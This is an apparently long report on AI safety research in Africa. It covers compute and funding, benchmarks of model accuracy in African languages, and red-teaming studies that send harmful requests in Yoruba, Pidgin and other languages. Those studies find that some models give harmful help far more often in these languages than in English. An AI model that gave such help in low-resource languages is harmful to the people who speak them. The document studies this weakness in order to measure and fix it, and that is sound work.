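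A widely quoted comparison of GPU prices with income is probably wrong, at least when applied to the A100. *Bridging the new digital divide*, from the mobile phone industry's trade body GSMA, reports that a GPU costs 75% of GDP per person in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*, a Brookings essay from February 2025, gives the same percentages for an A100. But 75% of Kenya's GDP per person is only about $1,500, and a new A100 costs several times that, so buying one would be a much heavier burden. The percentages may refer to a gaming card or to some period of rental.

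### What open-weight models allow

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can run it as often as she likes without asking the developer. She can examine its internal computations, retrain it, remove its safeguards to see what behavior they prevented, and repeat the same test a year later. She normally can't do any of this with a model that users reach only through the developer's servers.

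Running a model requires enough memory to hold its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes, or at least two 80-gigabyte A100s. Researchers can compress a model to make it fit, but compression may change the behaviour they are trying to measure. Many African researchers will therefore end up studying small models, whose failures may differ from those of large ones.

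The Brookings essay uses "open-access AI" more broadly, to include models that a developer offers only through its own servers. It argues that African researchers remain dependent on developers because developers alone decide what to share and with whom. This is clearly right about models reached through a server, since the company can cut off access. It is less true of weights that people have already downloaded. The developer's control over those lies mostly in its earlier choices about which model to release, under what licence, and with how much information about the training data. The developer can also keep its next model closed, and the essay notes that OpenAI and the French company Mistral both became less open over time.

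Sienka Dounia, an alignment researcher at the ILINA Program, told the essay's author in January 2025 that he had met scepticism when asking for access to models. His account is useful because so few people on the continent do this work. But the essay does not say which developers he approached or whether they agreed, and little-known researchers in other regions may get the same response. Comparing how developers respond to similar applications from cities such as Nairobi and Warsaw could test whether location makes a difference.

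The essay's other main worry has partly passed. In January 2025 the United States introduced a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, with exceptions for 18 allies, none of them African. The rule did not cover weights that were already public, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. But a foreign government could restrict access again, and African researchers would have little say.

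The essay proposes that African researchers offer something developers lack, such as teams of multilingual evaluators, in return for model access. This is a sensible bargain for a group that wants to test multilingual models, but it would not help much with research unrelated to Africa, such as finding out whether a model hides its reasoning.

### Papers, mentors and travel

Access to published work is a smaller problem in AI safety than in most sciences. The main machine learning conferences put their papers online for free, authors usually post preprints (versions released before or without journal review), and AI companies publish safety reports on their websites. Alignment researchers also discuss early results on sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where anyone can read and comment. A student in Lusaka can read most of the technical literature the day it appears, as long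 as the power and internet are working. The Brookings essay cites an average of 87 blackouts a year in sub-Saharan countries, compared with one in North America.

Paywalls are more of an obstacle to safety research in the broad sense. Someone studying how a clinic or university uses an AI system may need journals in medicine, law or education, many of which still charge for access. Schemes such as Research4Life give institutions in poorer countries free or cheap subscriptions, but an independent researcher may not belong to an eligible institution.

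Much of what a new researcher needs to know is not written down. An experienced colleague can tell her that three teams have tried her idea and given up, or that a widely cited benchmark is full of errors. Researchers in London or Berkeley learn such things in casual conversation. Fellowships in Nairobi and Cape Town now provide some of this knowledge locally, and Dounia is a former ILINA fellow. But these programs have few experienced researchers to act as mentors, and good ones often leave. Korir and colleagues report that African universities struggle to keep people with advanced computing skills because industry pays more.

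Conferences are the other main way to meet people, and the best figures come from one held in Africa, ICLR 2023 in Kigali. According to Akintande and Keller in the *Nairobi Law Monthly*, only 299 of its more than 6,000 participants were of African origin, and more than 80% of those lived outside the continent. That leaves fewer than 60 who lived in Africa, or about 1% of participants. Brazil alone had more than six times as many when it hosted the conference in 2026.

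Holding a conference in Africa is evidently not enough to get African residents to attend. Researchers told Akintande and Keller that attendance cost too much, and most of the Africans living abroad had a foreign sponsor. Many Africans can enter Rwanda easily, so visas cannot fully explain the low attendance. Visas are a bigger barrier to meetings in North America or Europe. Akintande and Keller describe refusals as a serious problem because attendance often counts towards promotion, but they give no refusal rate. A useful figure would also include people who never applied because they expected a refusal or could not afford the fee.

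### Who pays for the research

The main public funders are Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). Their joint £58 million programme, AI for Development, supports AI laboratories, language tools and policy work in several African countries. It funds the African Compute Initiative and the safety hub at the University of Cape Town. The university's announcement does not list the amount for either, so £58 million is a very generous upper limit on the programme's safety spending.

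Private funding comes in smaller, less visible amounts. The Global Center on AI Governance lists Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, and Google among its research partners. One of the Center's projects trained data protection authorities and produced a paper on cloud policy, apparently with Google, which sells cloud services. *Pan-African Research Consortium Launches 4-Year AI Governance Project* (Whitehead, 2026) links the Volkswagen Foundation to a four-year project by African and European organisations to bring African perspectives into AI rules. All of this is governance work, and little of it would involve testing a model.

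In the United States and Britain, much independent alignment research depends on philanthropies concerned with catastrophic risks, such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. These funders are more likely than a development agency to support a Kenyan who wants to study deception in language models rather than problems specific to Kenya. It is unclear how much of their money reaches African groups.

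Language data attracts more interest. The Lacuna Fund, which the Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and IDRC started in 2020 with $4 million, pays for labelled datasets in fields such as agriculture, health and language. In August 2026 another programme, LINGUA Africa, chose 26 projects that cover more than 50 African languages and are tied to uses in health, farming and justice (Whitehead, 2026). Safety researchers can reuse some of this data, because testing a model in a language requires text in that language. But translated farming questions, for example, can't be used to test whether a model will help someone write a threatening letter.

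Funding for using AI is larger still. Cassava's $720 million is a commercial investment, and Huawei announced plans in 2023 to spend $430 million on AI infrastructure in Africa over five years. African governments have endorsed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, though that sum is a goal rather than money already raised. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation are paying to put AI into African clinics. Programmes like these may include some safety checks, but their main purpose is to get systems into use.

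Foreign funders have considerable influence over African AI research. Akintande and Keller write that most money for African machine learning research comes from outside the continent. The Brookings essay advises safety researchers to seek development funding by explaining how safety failures would damage, for example, an education project. The advice is practical, but a researcher who follows it will study misinformation in schools before studying whether models resist correction. The African Compute Initiative will likewise extend compute access to laboratories and hubs that the British and Canadian agencies already support.

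African researchers might not choose very different questions if they controlled the money. African governments also put development first, and the researchers at the Cape Town workshop named language, health and climate themselves. They may have been thinking of what funders like or of what they wanted to do. One way to find out would be to compare the projects researchers propose when they can ask for anything with the ones that get funded. The University of Cape Town plans to use money from the same two agencies to study who gets to use its new cluster and what keeps others out.

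## Benchmark tests of accuracy in African languages

The result of a safety test in Hausa or Amharic depends first on whether the model understands the language. A model that mistakes a question about stopping a medicine for one about starting it can give dangerous advice, even if its developer trained it carefully. To measure understanding, researchers ask a model the same benchmark questions in English and in other languages and compare the share of right answers. In 2024 the gap was very wide. The best models have now nearly closed it in the few African languages for which developers report results, but cheaper models have not, and most African languages have no standard test.

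### Why models do worse

Language models learn a language mostly from web text, and little of it is in African languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examined FineWeb2, a widely used collection of over 4 billion web documents in languages other than English. French accounts for 332 million of these documents, while all African languages together account for less than 0.5%, or at most about 23 million. *Uhura* (Bayes, Azime and colleagues, 2024) puts each African language's share of the usual training collections at 0.01% or less. A Wolof word may appear only a few times in training, too few for a model to learn its different meanings.

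Models' accuracy in African languages follows the amount of available text fairly closely. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 African languages and found the highest scores in Swahili, which has 2.4 gigabytes of text in one web collection, and the lowest in Wolof, which has 5 megabytes. For the same 14 languages, Azime and colleagues calculated a rank correlation between the amount of text and GPT-4o's score of 0.85 for sorting sentences by topic and 0.64 for translation (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). They advise caution because 14 languages are few. Languages with more text also tend to have better translation software and more trained annotators, so the correlation cannot isolate the effect of text.

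Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens. Its list of tokens comes from letter sequences that are frequent in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words get a token each, while words in other languages are split into small pieces. Many tokenisers split a character that is not on the list into bytes, the units in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, an Amharic character takes three, and a Yoruba ọ́, with its dot and tone mark, takes five. The table shows how this can split "I want water" and its Amharic translation.

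| Sentence | How the tokeniser splits it | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| I want water | One token per word | 3 |
| ውሃ እፈልጋለሁ | One token per character, including the space | 9 |
| ውሃ እፈልጋለሁ | One token per byte | 25 |

The actual count varies by model, and a tokeniser trained on plenty of Amharic text could need fewer than nine tokens. Extra tokens raise the cost and make a long conversation reach the model's length limit sooner. The model also has to work out each word from fragments that mean nothing alone. Azime and colleagues suspect that this explains Amharic's weak translation scores, but they did not test the idea, for instance by training the same model with two tokenisers. The scores may also be low partly because the scoring method counts matching characters. An Amharic character normally stands for a consonant and a vowel together, so one wrong vowel makes the whole character count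 as wrong.

Developers can make up for missing text by translating English material, but automatic translation into African languages is often poor. Azime and colleagues warn that safety tests built on it may miss failures. Translating in the opposite direction helps some models. In *IrokoBench*, Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) machine-translated African-language questions into English before the models answered them. The average score of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, rose from 34.0% to 46.5%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did much better on the original questions, fell from 58.3% to 49.1%, presumably because the translation added mistakes.

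In the later stages of training, developers use sample instructions with good answers, as well as the preferences of human raters. Bayes and colleagues report that over two-thirds of the instruction data is in English. If few raters can read Igbo, the model gets little correction when its Igbo is clumsy or wrong. A shortage of African-language raters is a reasonable guess, but there is hardly any direct evidence about the raters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentions workers who choose between answers, but its description of them doesn't include their languages. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to fill this gap for Wolof, using both kinds of later training and human checks on the translations and the LLM judge.

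### Results from 2024 and early 2025

AfroBench is the broadest of the benchmarks. It covers 64 African languages and 15 tasks, from labelling parts of speech to summarising news. The paper first appeared in 2023, and its current version includes models released well after that. Running the full benchmark cost about $2,500 per model for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so Ojo and colleagues made a smaller version, AfroBench-Lite, with seven tasks in 14 African languages and English.

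IrokoBench covers 17 African languages and requires more reasoning. Professional translators produced its three sets of questions, which cover school mathematics, general knowledge, and whether one sentence follows from another. Adelani and colleagues tested 16 models on it. Uhura covers six languages (Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu). One half consists of science questions for children aged about 8 to 13, and the other is a translation of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, on subjects such as health and law, that have a common but false answer.

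| Test | Model | English | African average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfroBench-Lite | GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 |
| AfroBench-Lite | Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| IrokoBench | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.6 | 58.3 | 24.3 |
| IrokoBench | Gemma 2 27B | 76.3 | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| Uhura, science | GPT-4o | 94.9 | 77.0 | 17.9 |
| Uhura, science | Gemma 2 27B | 95.0 | 42.9 | 52.1 |
| Uhura, truthfulness | GPT-4o | 80.4 | 58.1 | 22.3 |
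| Uhura, truthfulness | Gemma 2 27B | 73.6 | 43.5 | 30.1 |

Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, did about as well as GPT-4o on the English science questions but got only 28% of the Yoruba ones right, barely better than guessing among four options. Testing it only in English would not have revealed this gap.

The three benchmarks' results agree, but they are not independent. AfroBench includes all of IrokoBench's questions and Uhura's science questions, and David Adelani co-wrote all three papers. AfroBench also reports each model's best result from several wordings of the prompt, which tends to give higher scores than asking once, as people ordinarily do.

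These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and they were changing fast even then. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 25% of Uhura's Hausa science questions correctly, no better than chance. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, answered 91% correctly. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.1% in Amharic in OpenAI's own test on the translated science questions. That is so far below chance that the model probably often failed to answer in the required form.

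The truthfulness gap closed more slowly. For o1-preview, the difference between English and the African average was 13 points on truthfulness and 7 on science. Bayes and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to generate false claims in African languages. They may well be right, but their test had the models choose among ready-made answers, so it did not show what the models would have written themselves. A model that misunderstood the question would also lose marks. Most of the false beliefs in TruthfulQA are American or European, so the test would not reveal whether a model repeats a vaccine rumour common in Kano.

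OpenAI paid for the Uhura datasets, and its staff are among the authors, along with two people from the Equiano Institute. Uhura is one of the clearer cases of a frontier developer supporting a test that African researchers helped to build.

AfroBench also tests hate speech detection, which is closer to safety work. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled a Yoruba tweet that called Igbo people brainless as merely abusive. The label apparently reflected the insult but not the fact that it targeted an ethnic group. After five worked examples, the model gave the right label. Where Ojo and colleagues had training data, small models trained for a single task beat GPT-4o by about 11 points on average. For a narrow job such as filtering hate speech, labelled examples in the language may therefore help more than access to a bigger model.

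Azime and colleagues published newer AfroBench-Lite results in October 2026, although the models date from early 2025 or before. GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages, a gap of 14 points, compared with 19 for GPT-4o. The African average had risen by only one point, and the rest of the change came from a suspicious drop in the English score. GPT-4.1 was scored at 71% on the English knowledge questions, against 88% for GPT-4o. Meta's Llama 4 was scored at 11%, well below the 25% that guessing would give. The test software probably failed to read some of the answers, so these results are a poor guide to how far the gap had closed.

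One comparison of world regions used results for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B on tests that cover up to 200 languages. Africa had the lowest average of eight regions on tasks such as reading comprehension. The best of the three models scored 77.5% there, compared with 85.5% in South-East Asia and 93.1% in western, northern and southern Europe. Many small languages, such as Southwestern Dinka, pull down the African average.

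### Scores from 2026

The Claude Sonnet 4.6 document, from February 2026, has the most detailed recent figures. Anthropic used Global MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects in 42 languages, nine of them from sub-Saharan Africa (including Madagascar). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro |
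|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9 | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| Swahili | 87.0 | 90.6 | 88.7 |
| Amharic | 86.7 | 90.3 | 87.9 |
| Hausa | 84.1 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Malagasy | 83.9 | 89.8 | 88.2 |
| Somali | 82.3 | 90.0 | 87.9 |
| Shona | 82.2 | 89.3 | 87.4 |
| Yoruba | 80.3 | 86.2 | 82.4 |
| Chichewa | 78.8 | 88.0 | 85.5 |
| Igbo | 76.7 | 88.1 | 85.3 |
| Average of the nine | 82.4 | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| Gap from English | 10.5 | 5.4 | 6.4 |

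Anthropic tested all three models and its own did worst, so favouritism is not a major concern. On similar questions in AfroBench-Lite, GPT-4o had scored 25 points lower in African languages than in English. The comparison is rough, because that average included Wolof, Lingala and Luganda, which are among the languages where models score lowest and are not in Global MMLU. But most of the gap has clearly closed in languages such as Hausa and Swahili.

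On Global MMLU, Sonnet 4.6 got 7% of the questions wrong in English and 23% wrong in Igbo, more than three times as many. Gemini 3 Pro made about twice as many errors in Igbo as in English. Some of the Igbo errors may be due to poor translation, since the benchmark mixes professional translations with machine translations that volunteers only partly corrected.

Amharic scores higher than Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo in all three columns, although those three use the Latin alphabet and should split into fewer tokens. Extra tokens cost money, but they evidently do not stop a model from learning a language. The number of speakers does not explain the scores either. Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.9% in Kyrgyz, which has around 5 million speakers, and 84.1% in Hausa, which has 54 million native speakers by Bayes and colleagues' count. Anthropic groups both as low-resource languages, along with Nepali and Sinhala,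 in which the model scored higher than in any of the nine African languages. This supports Lemofouet and colleagues' complaint that the "low-resource" label hides how African languages compare with the rest.

Newer figures exist for only two of the languages. The current version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for software developers, gives each model's score as a percentage of its own English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 94.0% and 87.0%. In the October 2025 version, Claude Opus 4 had 89.5% in Swahili and 78.9% in Yoruba, and Haiku 3.5 had 64.7% and 46.1%. The older guide used a different set of translations, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the change in translations cannot explain most of it.

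Yoruba had the lowest score of the nine African languages for both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, so its rise is a good sign for the other eight. Their scores are harder to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives only an average of 94.0% across all 42 languages. If the 33 non-African languages averaged 95%, the nine African ones would average about 90%, but a reader could not tell this from the overall average.

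High scores on this test may also overstate how well the models understand Yoruba. The original English questions have been online for years, often with their answers, so a model that has memorised the English answer needs only enough Yoruba to recognise the question. A patient's own question is not on the web, so the model has to understand it without that help.

The Sonnet 4.6 document also shows that safety testing covers a narrower range of languages than accuracy testing. Anthropic reports the model's responses to harmful requests in seven languages, none of them native to sub-Saharan Africa.

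### The models people use

No good public figures seem to exist on which models people use in which African languages. Most users probably rely on free chatbots or on apps built around a cheap model, and few would pay for Fable 5.2 at its highest setting. Anthropic's figures all come from models that could reason at length before answering. Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points lower on Global MMLU as a whole with that reasoning turned off.

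OpenAI's 2025 results also varied by model version. According to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, the quick version of GPT-5 scored slightly below the older o3 in all 13 languages tested, while the version that reasons for longer scored slightly above o3 in Swahili and Yoruba. The quick version's shortfall is unsurprising, since OpenAI presents it as the successor to GPT-4o, not o3, but it still matters to people whose free accounts mostly give quick answers.

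Small and open-weight models still scored much lower in African languages than in English when researchers last measured them. Gemma 3 27B, released in March 2025, averaged 79.5 in English and 52.6 in African languages in Azime and colleagues' table. Newer open-weight models may do much better, but benchmark papers lag model releases by more than a year. This delay matters to the many African researchers and companies who can only afford models that run on one or two chips.

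Further training on African text is the usual remedy, with mixed results so far. AfroLlama, an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers adapted to five African languages, answered 41% of Uhura's Zulu science questions correctly, compared with 27% for the similar Llama 3.1 8B. But it answered 57% of the English questions correctly, compared with Llama's 85%. For people who switch between Zulu and English all day, the loss in English outweighs the gain in Zulu. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) tests different mixtures of training text on newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen 3, which the researchers chose for its strength in mathematics despite its limited support for African languages.

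### Languages and questions outside the tests

Africa has more than 2,000 languages. Azime and colleagues found enough data to rank 58 of them by readiness for a safety benchmark. They rated 15 "fully ready", 10 "mostly ready" and 33 "emerging". The other 97% or so fall into the lowest category, generally because they have no standard test. Counting languages overstates how many people are left out, since the top group includes widely spoken languages such as Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Yoruba. But Wolof, Lingala, Kikuyu and Tigrinya are only "emerging", though each has millions of speakers.

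"Ready" means that researchers could build a safety test, not that models work well in the language. The ranking also gives a language credit if a country where people speak it has a national AI policy. Both Northern and Southern Sotho are in the top group, yet when Azime and colleagues prompted GPT-4o in Sotho, it often failed to reply in Sotho. Some of those replies may have been in Sotho, because a program identified the language of each reply and such programs can confuse closely related languages.

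Even languages that have a test may be covered by only a few datasets. In AfroBench, 60% of the languages appear in fewer than five of the datasets, so a model's score in one of those languages may depend on little more than translation and topic classification. New tests also take time to develop. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes a test for Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, spoken in Namibia and Angola, that is still at the planning stage.

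Professional translators wrote most of these questions in a standard form of one language, which is not how many people write. Someone in Nairobi may begin a message in Swahili, name an illness in English and finish in Sheng, the city's slang. Uhura's translators could skip questions that were too hard to translate. Such questions often contain technical terms for which a real user would just use the English word. The main benchmarks do not show whether a model handles mixed-language messages better, because they contain some English, or worse, because its training included little text like them.

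Dialect and spelling cause similar trouble. In its document on GPT-4o, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations need to take more account of differences within a language. Yoruba speakers often leave out tone marks when they type, although the marks can distinguish one word from another. On an AfroBench task of restoring missing marks in five languages, GPT-4o scored only 55 out of 100 when given no examples. It may still understand unmarked messages, since people do so from context. A direct test would give models the same questions with and without the marks. Many people would rather speak than type, and then the answer also depends on speech recognition.

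Multiple-choice tests also check only whether a model can pick an answer, but users need one they can read, and writing is harder than picking. Azime and colleagues found that translation into African languages was the hardest task for models in AfroBench-Lite, so they gave it extra weight in their ranking. A model could choose the right option in Igbo nine times out of ten and still explain a dose so badly that a reader takes the wrong one.

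The main language benchmarks mostly avoid questions whose correct answers vary from place to place. For IrokoBench, Adelani and colleagues chose five subjects that they considered culturally neutral, including elementary mathematics and international law. This was sensible for comparing languages, because a wrong answer then suggests a language problem. However, a high score is therefore weak evidence that a model knows which malaria drug a Ugandan clinic would use first, or that 911 is not the emergency number in most African countries.

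*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) does address local context, though only in medicine. Its questions come from African health workers and others. *KGARevion* (2024), a paper on a medical question-answering system tested on the dataset, reports that the dataset has 15,275 questions from more than 500 contributors in 16 countries, covering 32 medical specialties. Olatunji and colleagues found that models did worse on the multiple-choice questions than on those from the American medical licensing exam, and that small models struggled to reach a pass mark. These were 2024 models, and today's would probably score much higher.

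The questions in AfriMed-QA are in English. A model could score well on them and on Global MMLU in Yoruba without anyone having checked whether it gives a Yoruba-speaking patient the advice a Nigerian doctor would.

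## Experiments on harmful requests in African languages

A model that can answer a science question in Hausa can also understand a request in Hausa for help with fraud, but it may not refuse, because developers teach models to refuse mainly with English examples. Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed studies since 2023, which have generally found weaker safeguards in low-resource languages. The challenge behind GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* added 4,216 verified failures, mostly in African languages, to this evidence.

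When a model does not help with a fraud, it may have identified the request as harmful or failed to interpret it. A count of harmful answers does not distinguish these cases, but AfriGuard, a dataset released in October 2026, helps to do so.

### How the researchers built AfriGuard

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Azime and Alabi also led the report that ranked African languages by readiness for a safety test. The international network of safety institutes had already included Swahili in a multi-country test, but most of the other nine languages had little or no safety data.

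The researchers first drew up ten categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and criminal activity. They combined an existing English benchmark and the usage rules of OpenAI and Anthropic with two African sources, the agenda by Segun and colleagues and Research ICT Africa's webinar account. Two categories are less familiar from English tests. "Systemic risks" covers large-scale threats such as sabotage of infrastructure, and "ethical and moral risk" covers deception or manipulation that may be legal.

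Grok 3, a language model from the American company xAI, then wrote about 500 short scenarios in English for each language, set in countries where people speak it. For each scenario it wrote two safe requests and two unsafe ones, or about 2,000 requests per language. One Swahili scenario concerns fake charity appeals for refugees in Goma, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. In a safe request, the user asks how to register a charity there, and in an unsafe one, the user asks for a fraudulent appeal. A model that treats every mention of refugees or Goma as dangerous would misjudge the safe requests.

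Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and native speakers corrected them. Three annotators per language, all living in the region, also rated how plausible the scenarios were, labelled each request safe or unsafe, and chose its category. They rated nearly all the scenarios plausible in every language except Wolof, where the figure was 85%, though a middling score of 3 out of 5 was enough to count as plausible.

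All three annotators agreed on the safe or unsafe label for 98.8% of requests. This is less impressive because the researchers calculated the final figures after asking annotators with low agreement to review their work. The Wolof annotators agreed on every request, even when choosing among ten categories, which rarely happens when people judge independently.

### Recognising a harmful request

In the first test, a model only labels each request as safe or unsafe, which is the job of a guardrail model. Azime and colleagues scored the labels with F1, a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. About half of the requests are unsafe, so random labels would score around 50%. Nearly half of the guardrail models scored 53.1% or less in the African languages. UbuntuGuard, an earlier benchmark based on written safety policies, also found large drops in performance in African languages.

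WildGuard and Meta's Llama Guard tended to let harmful requests through, while most of the other guardrail models flagged too many safe ones. In a Twi chatbot, missing harmful requests exposes users to harm, and flagging safe ones blocks ordinary questions.

General-purpose models did much better. The best open-weight one, AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, which its developers had trained further on African text, scored 90.6%. The AfriGuard researchers also trained a guardrail model with only 270 million parameters that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. A model that small can run on modest hardware, so it would suit the many African companies with few GPUs. But Grok generated the requests used for both training and testing, and real users may phrase theirs quite differently.

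Naming the type of harm was harder for every model. The best scored about 55% in the African languages, and the guardrail models averaged 33% or less. No model exceeded 17% on ethical and moral risk or 33% on systemic risks, although Claude Opus 5 reached 85% on intellectual property violations.

Language explains little of the low category scores. Sunflower, a model adapted to African languages, scored 58% in English and 55% in the African languages. Overlap between the categories is a more likely cause. A fake charity appeal, for example, is both criminal and deceptive, but annotators had to choose one label. They worked from a guide with examples, whereas four of the five sets of instructions for the models listed only the category names. A model could therefore interpret a request correctly and still choose a different label from the annotators. The low category scores matter less for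 safety than failures to detect harm, because a filter can block a harmful request without categorizing it correctly.

### Answering the request

In the second part of the study, ten models answered the requests, and an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, graded 2,500 answers per model. It scored each answer 1, 3, 5 or 7 on each of safety, cultural understanding and language quality. The researchers converted the average scores to a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for seven of the models.

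| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Gap | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 22.3 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 19.8 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
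| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, was almost as safe in the African languages as in English. The safety score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, was less than half as high in the African languages as in English. The difference between the two models was 23 points in English and 64 in the African languages, so testing only in English would have understated it.

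These scores are average marks, so Llama's 32.2 is not the percentage of requests it handled safely. They also cover harmless requests, and a model loses marks for refusing to explain how to register a charity. Most importantly, an incoherent or irrelevant answer counts as poor safety handling under the judge's instructions, even when it contains nothing harmful. Llama's language score of 8.4 suggests that many of its answers were close to gibberish. Its low safety score is therefore good evidence that it did not refuse properly, but not that it gave much dangerous help.

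### Non-answers that look like refusals

The researchers call this kind of failure "incidental non-assistance". The model fails to help with a harmful request only because it misunderstood it, wrote in the wrong language, or produced something unusable. Many safety tests count any answer without harmful content as a success, so a model can pass because of its poor grasp of the language.

Suppose testers send a model 100 harmful requests in Igbo. The model helps with 40 and doesn't help with the other 60, so its refusal rate appears to be 60%. A native speaker then reads those 60 responses and finds that 40 are confused or off topic. Only 20 are refusals, so the true refusal rate is 20%.

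The model understood 60 of the requests and refused 20 of those, or a third. If its developer improves its Igbo enough for it to understand all 100 requests, without changing how it handles harmful ones, it will still refuse about a third, and the number of harmful answers will rise from 40 to 67.

| | Understood | Refused | Harmful help | Confused answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Igbo | 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
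| Better Igbo, same safeguards | 100 | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| Better Igbo, refuses 90% of harmful requests it understands | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

If *u* is the share of harmful requests that a model understands and *r* is the share of those that it refuses, the share that gets harmful help is *u* × (1 − *r*). This share can be low because *u* is small or because *r* is large. Only a large *r* will keep people safe once the model learns the language, but a test that just counts harmful answers cannot distinguish the two. The formula assumes that confused answers are harmless, but a garbled answer about a medicine can be dangerous.

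In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model with no safety training in Hausa appeared to refuse every harmful Hausa request, but an LLM judge rated 96% of those refusals as low quality.

### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

The clearest evidence from human graders is in Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*. The study used 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole widely spoken in Nigeria. The researchers adapted 172 requests from existing English datasets and wrote the other 228 about Nigerian politics, ethnic relations and everyday life. The harmful purpose was explicit in all 400 requests.

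Six models answered all 1,200 versions. Two native speakers per language then graded a 30% sample, separately recording whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the request. A third person settled disagreements. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Model | Understood, English | Understood, Yoruba | Understood, Pidgin | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Harmful, Pidgin |
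|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98 | 92 | 98 | 13 | 6 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50 | 72 | 55 | 18 | 41 | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74 | 31 | 68 | 16 | 31 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 8 | 50 | 34 | 11 | 46 |
| Qwen3 32B | 99 | 8 | 87 | 13 | 1 | 28 |
| Aya 101 | 68 | 28 | 52 | 60 | 25 | 48 |

Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers to only 1% of the Yoruba requests. This doesn't show that the model is safe in Yoruba, because it understood only 8% of the requests and refused just 1%. In Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, it understood 87% and gave harmful answers to 28%. Llama 3.1 8B shows a similar pattern, with harmful answers to 11% of requests in Yoruba and 46% in Pidgin. Some of its Yoruba answers repeated the request over and over.

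Incomprehension explains only some of the results. GPT-4o mini refused 47% of the English requests but only 1% of the Yoruba ones, and its harmful answers rose from 18% to 41%. It evidently understood enough Yoruba to help but seldom detected the danger or acted on it. The worked example predicts this outcome for a model whose safeguards lag behind its language skills.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's results show that the outcome is avoidable. In every language, it understood at least 92% of the requests, refused more than half, and gave harmful answers to at most 13%. Including a language in training does not by itself make a model good at that language or safe in it. Aya 101's developers designed it to cover 101 languages, including Yoruba, but it understood little Yoruba and had the highest rate of harmful answers in English.

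The type of request also mattered. Across the six models, requests for ethnic, regional or religious stereotypes drew harmful answers 44% of the time in Pidgin, compared with 26% in English. The models refused 9% of these requests in Pidgin but 52% of requests for dangerous instructions. Safeguards seem to handle obviously criminal requests better than requests that take some knowledge of how Nigerians insult each other to recognize as harmful.

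Some of the comprehension figures are doubtful. GPT-4o mini writes fluent English, so it is very unlikely to have misunderstood half of the English requests. It refused nearly the same share, and the annotators may have counted many of its refusals as a lack of understanding. They clearly did not do this for Gemini, which refused 69% of the English requests and scored 98% for comprehension. Anyanwu and colleagues graded only about 120 answers per model in each language, so each percentage could easily be off by nine points in either direction. The rise from 1% to 28% for Qwen is far too large to be chance, but a difference such as 18% versus 23% could be.

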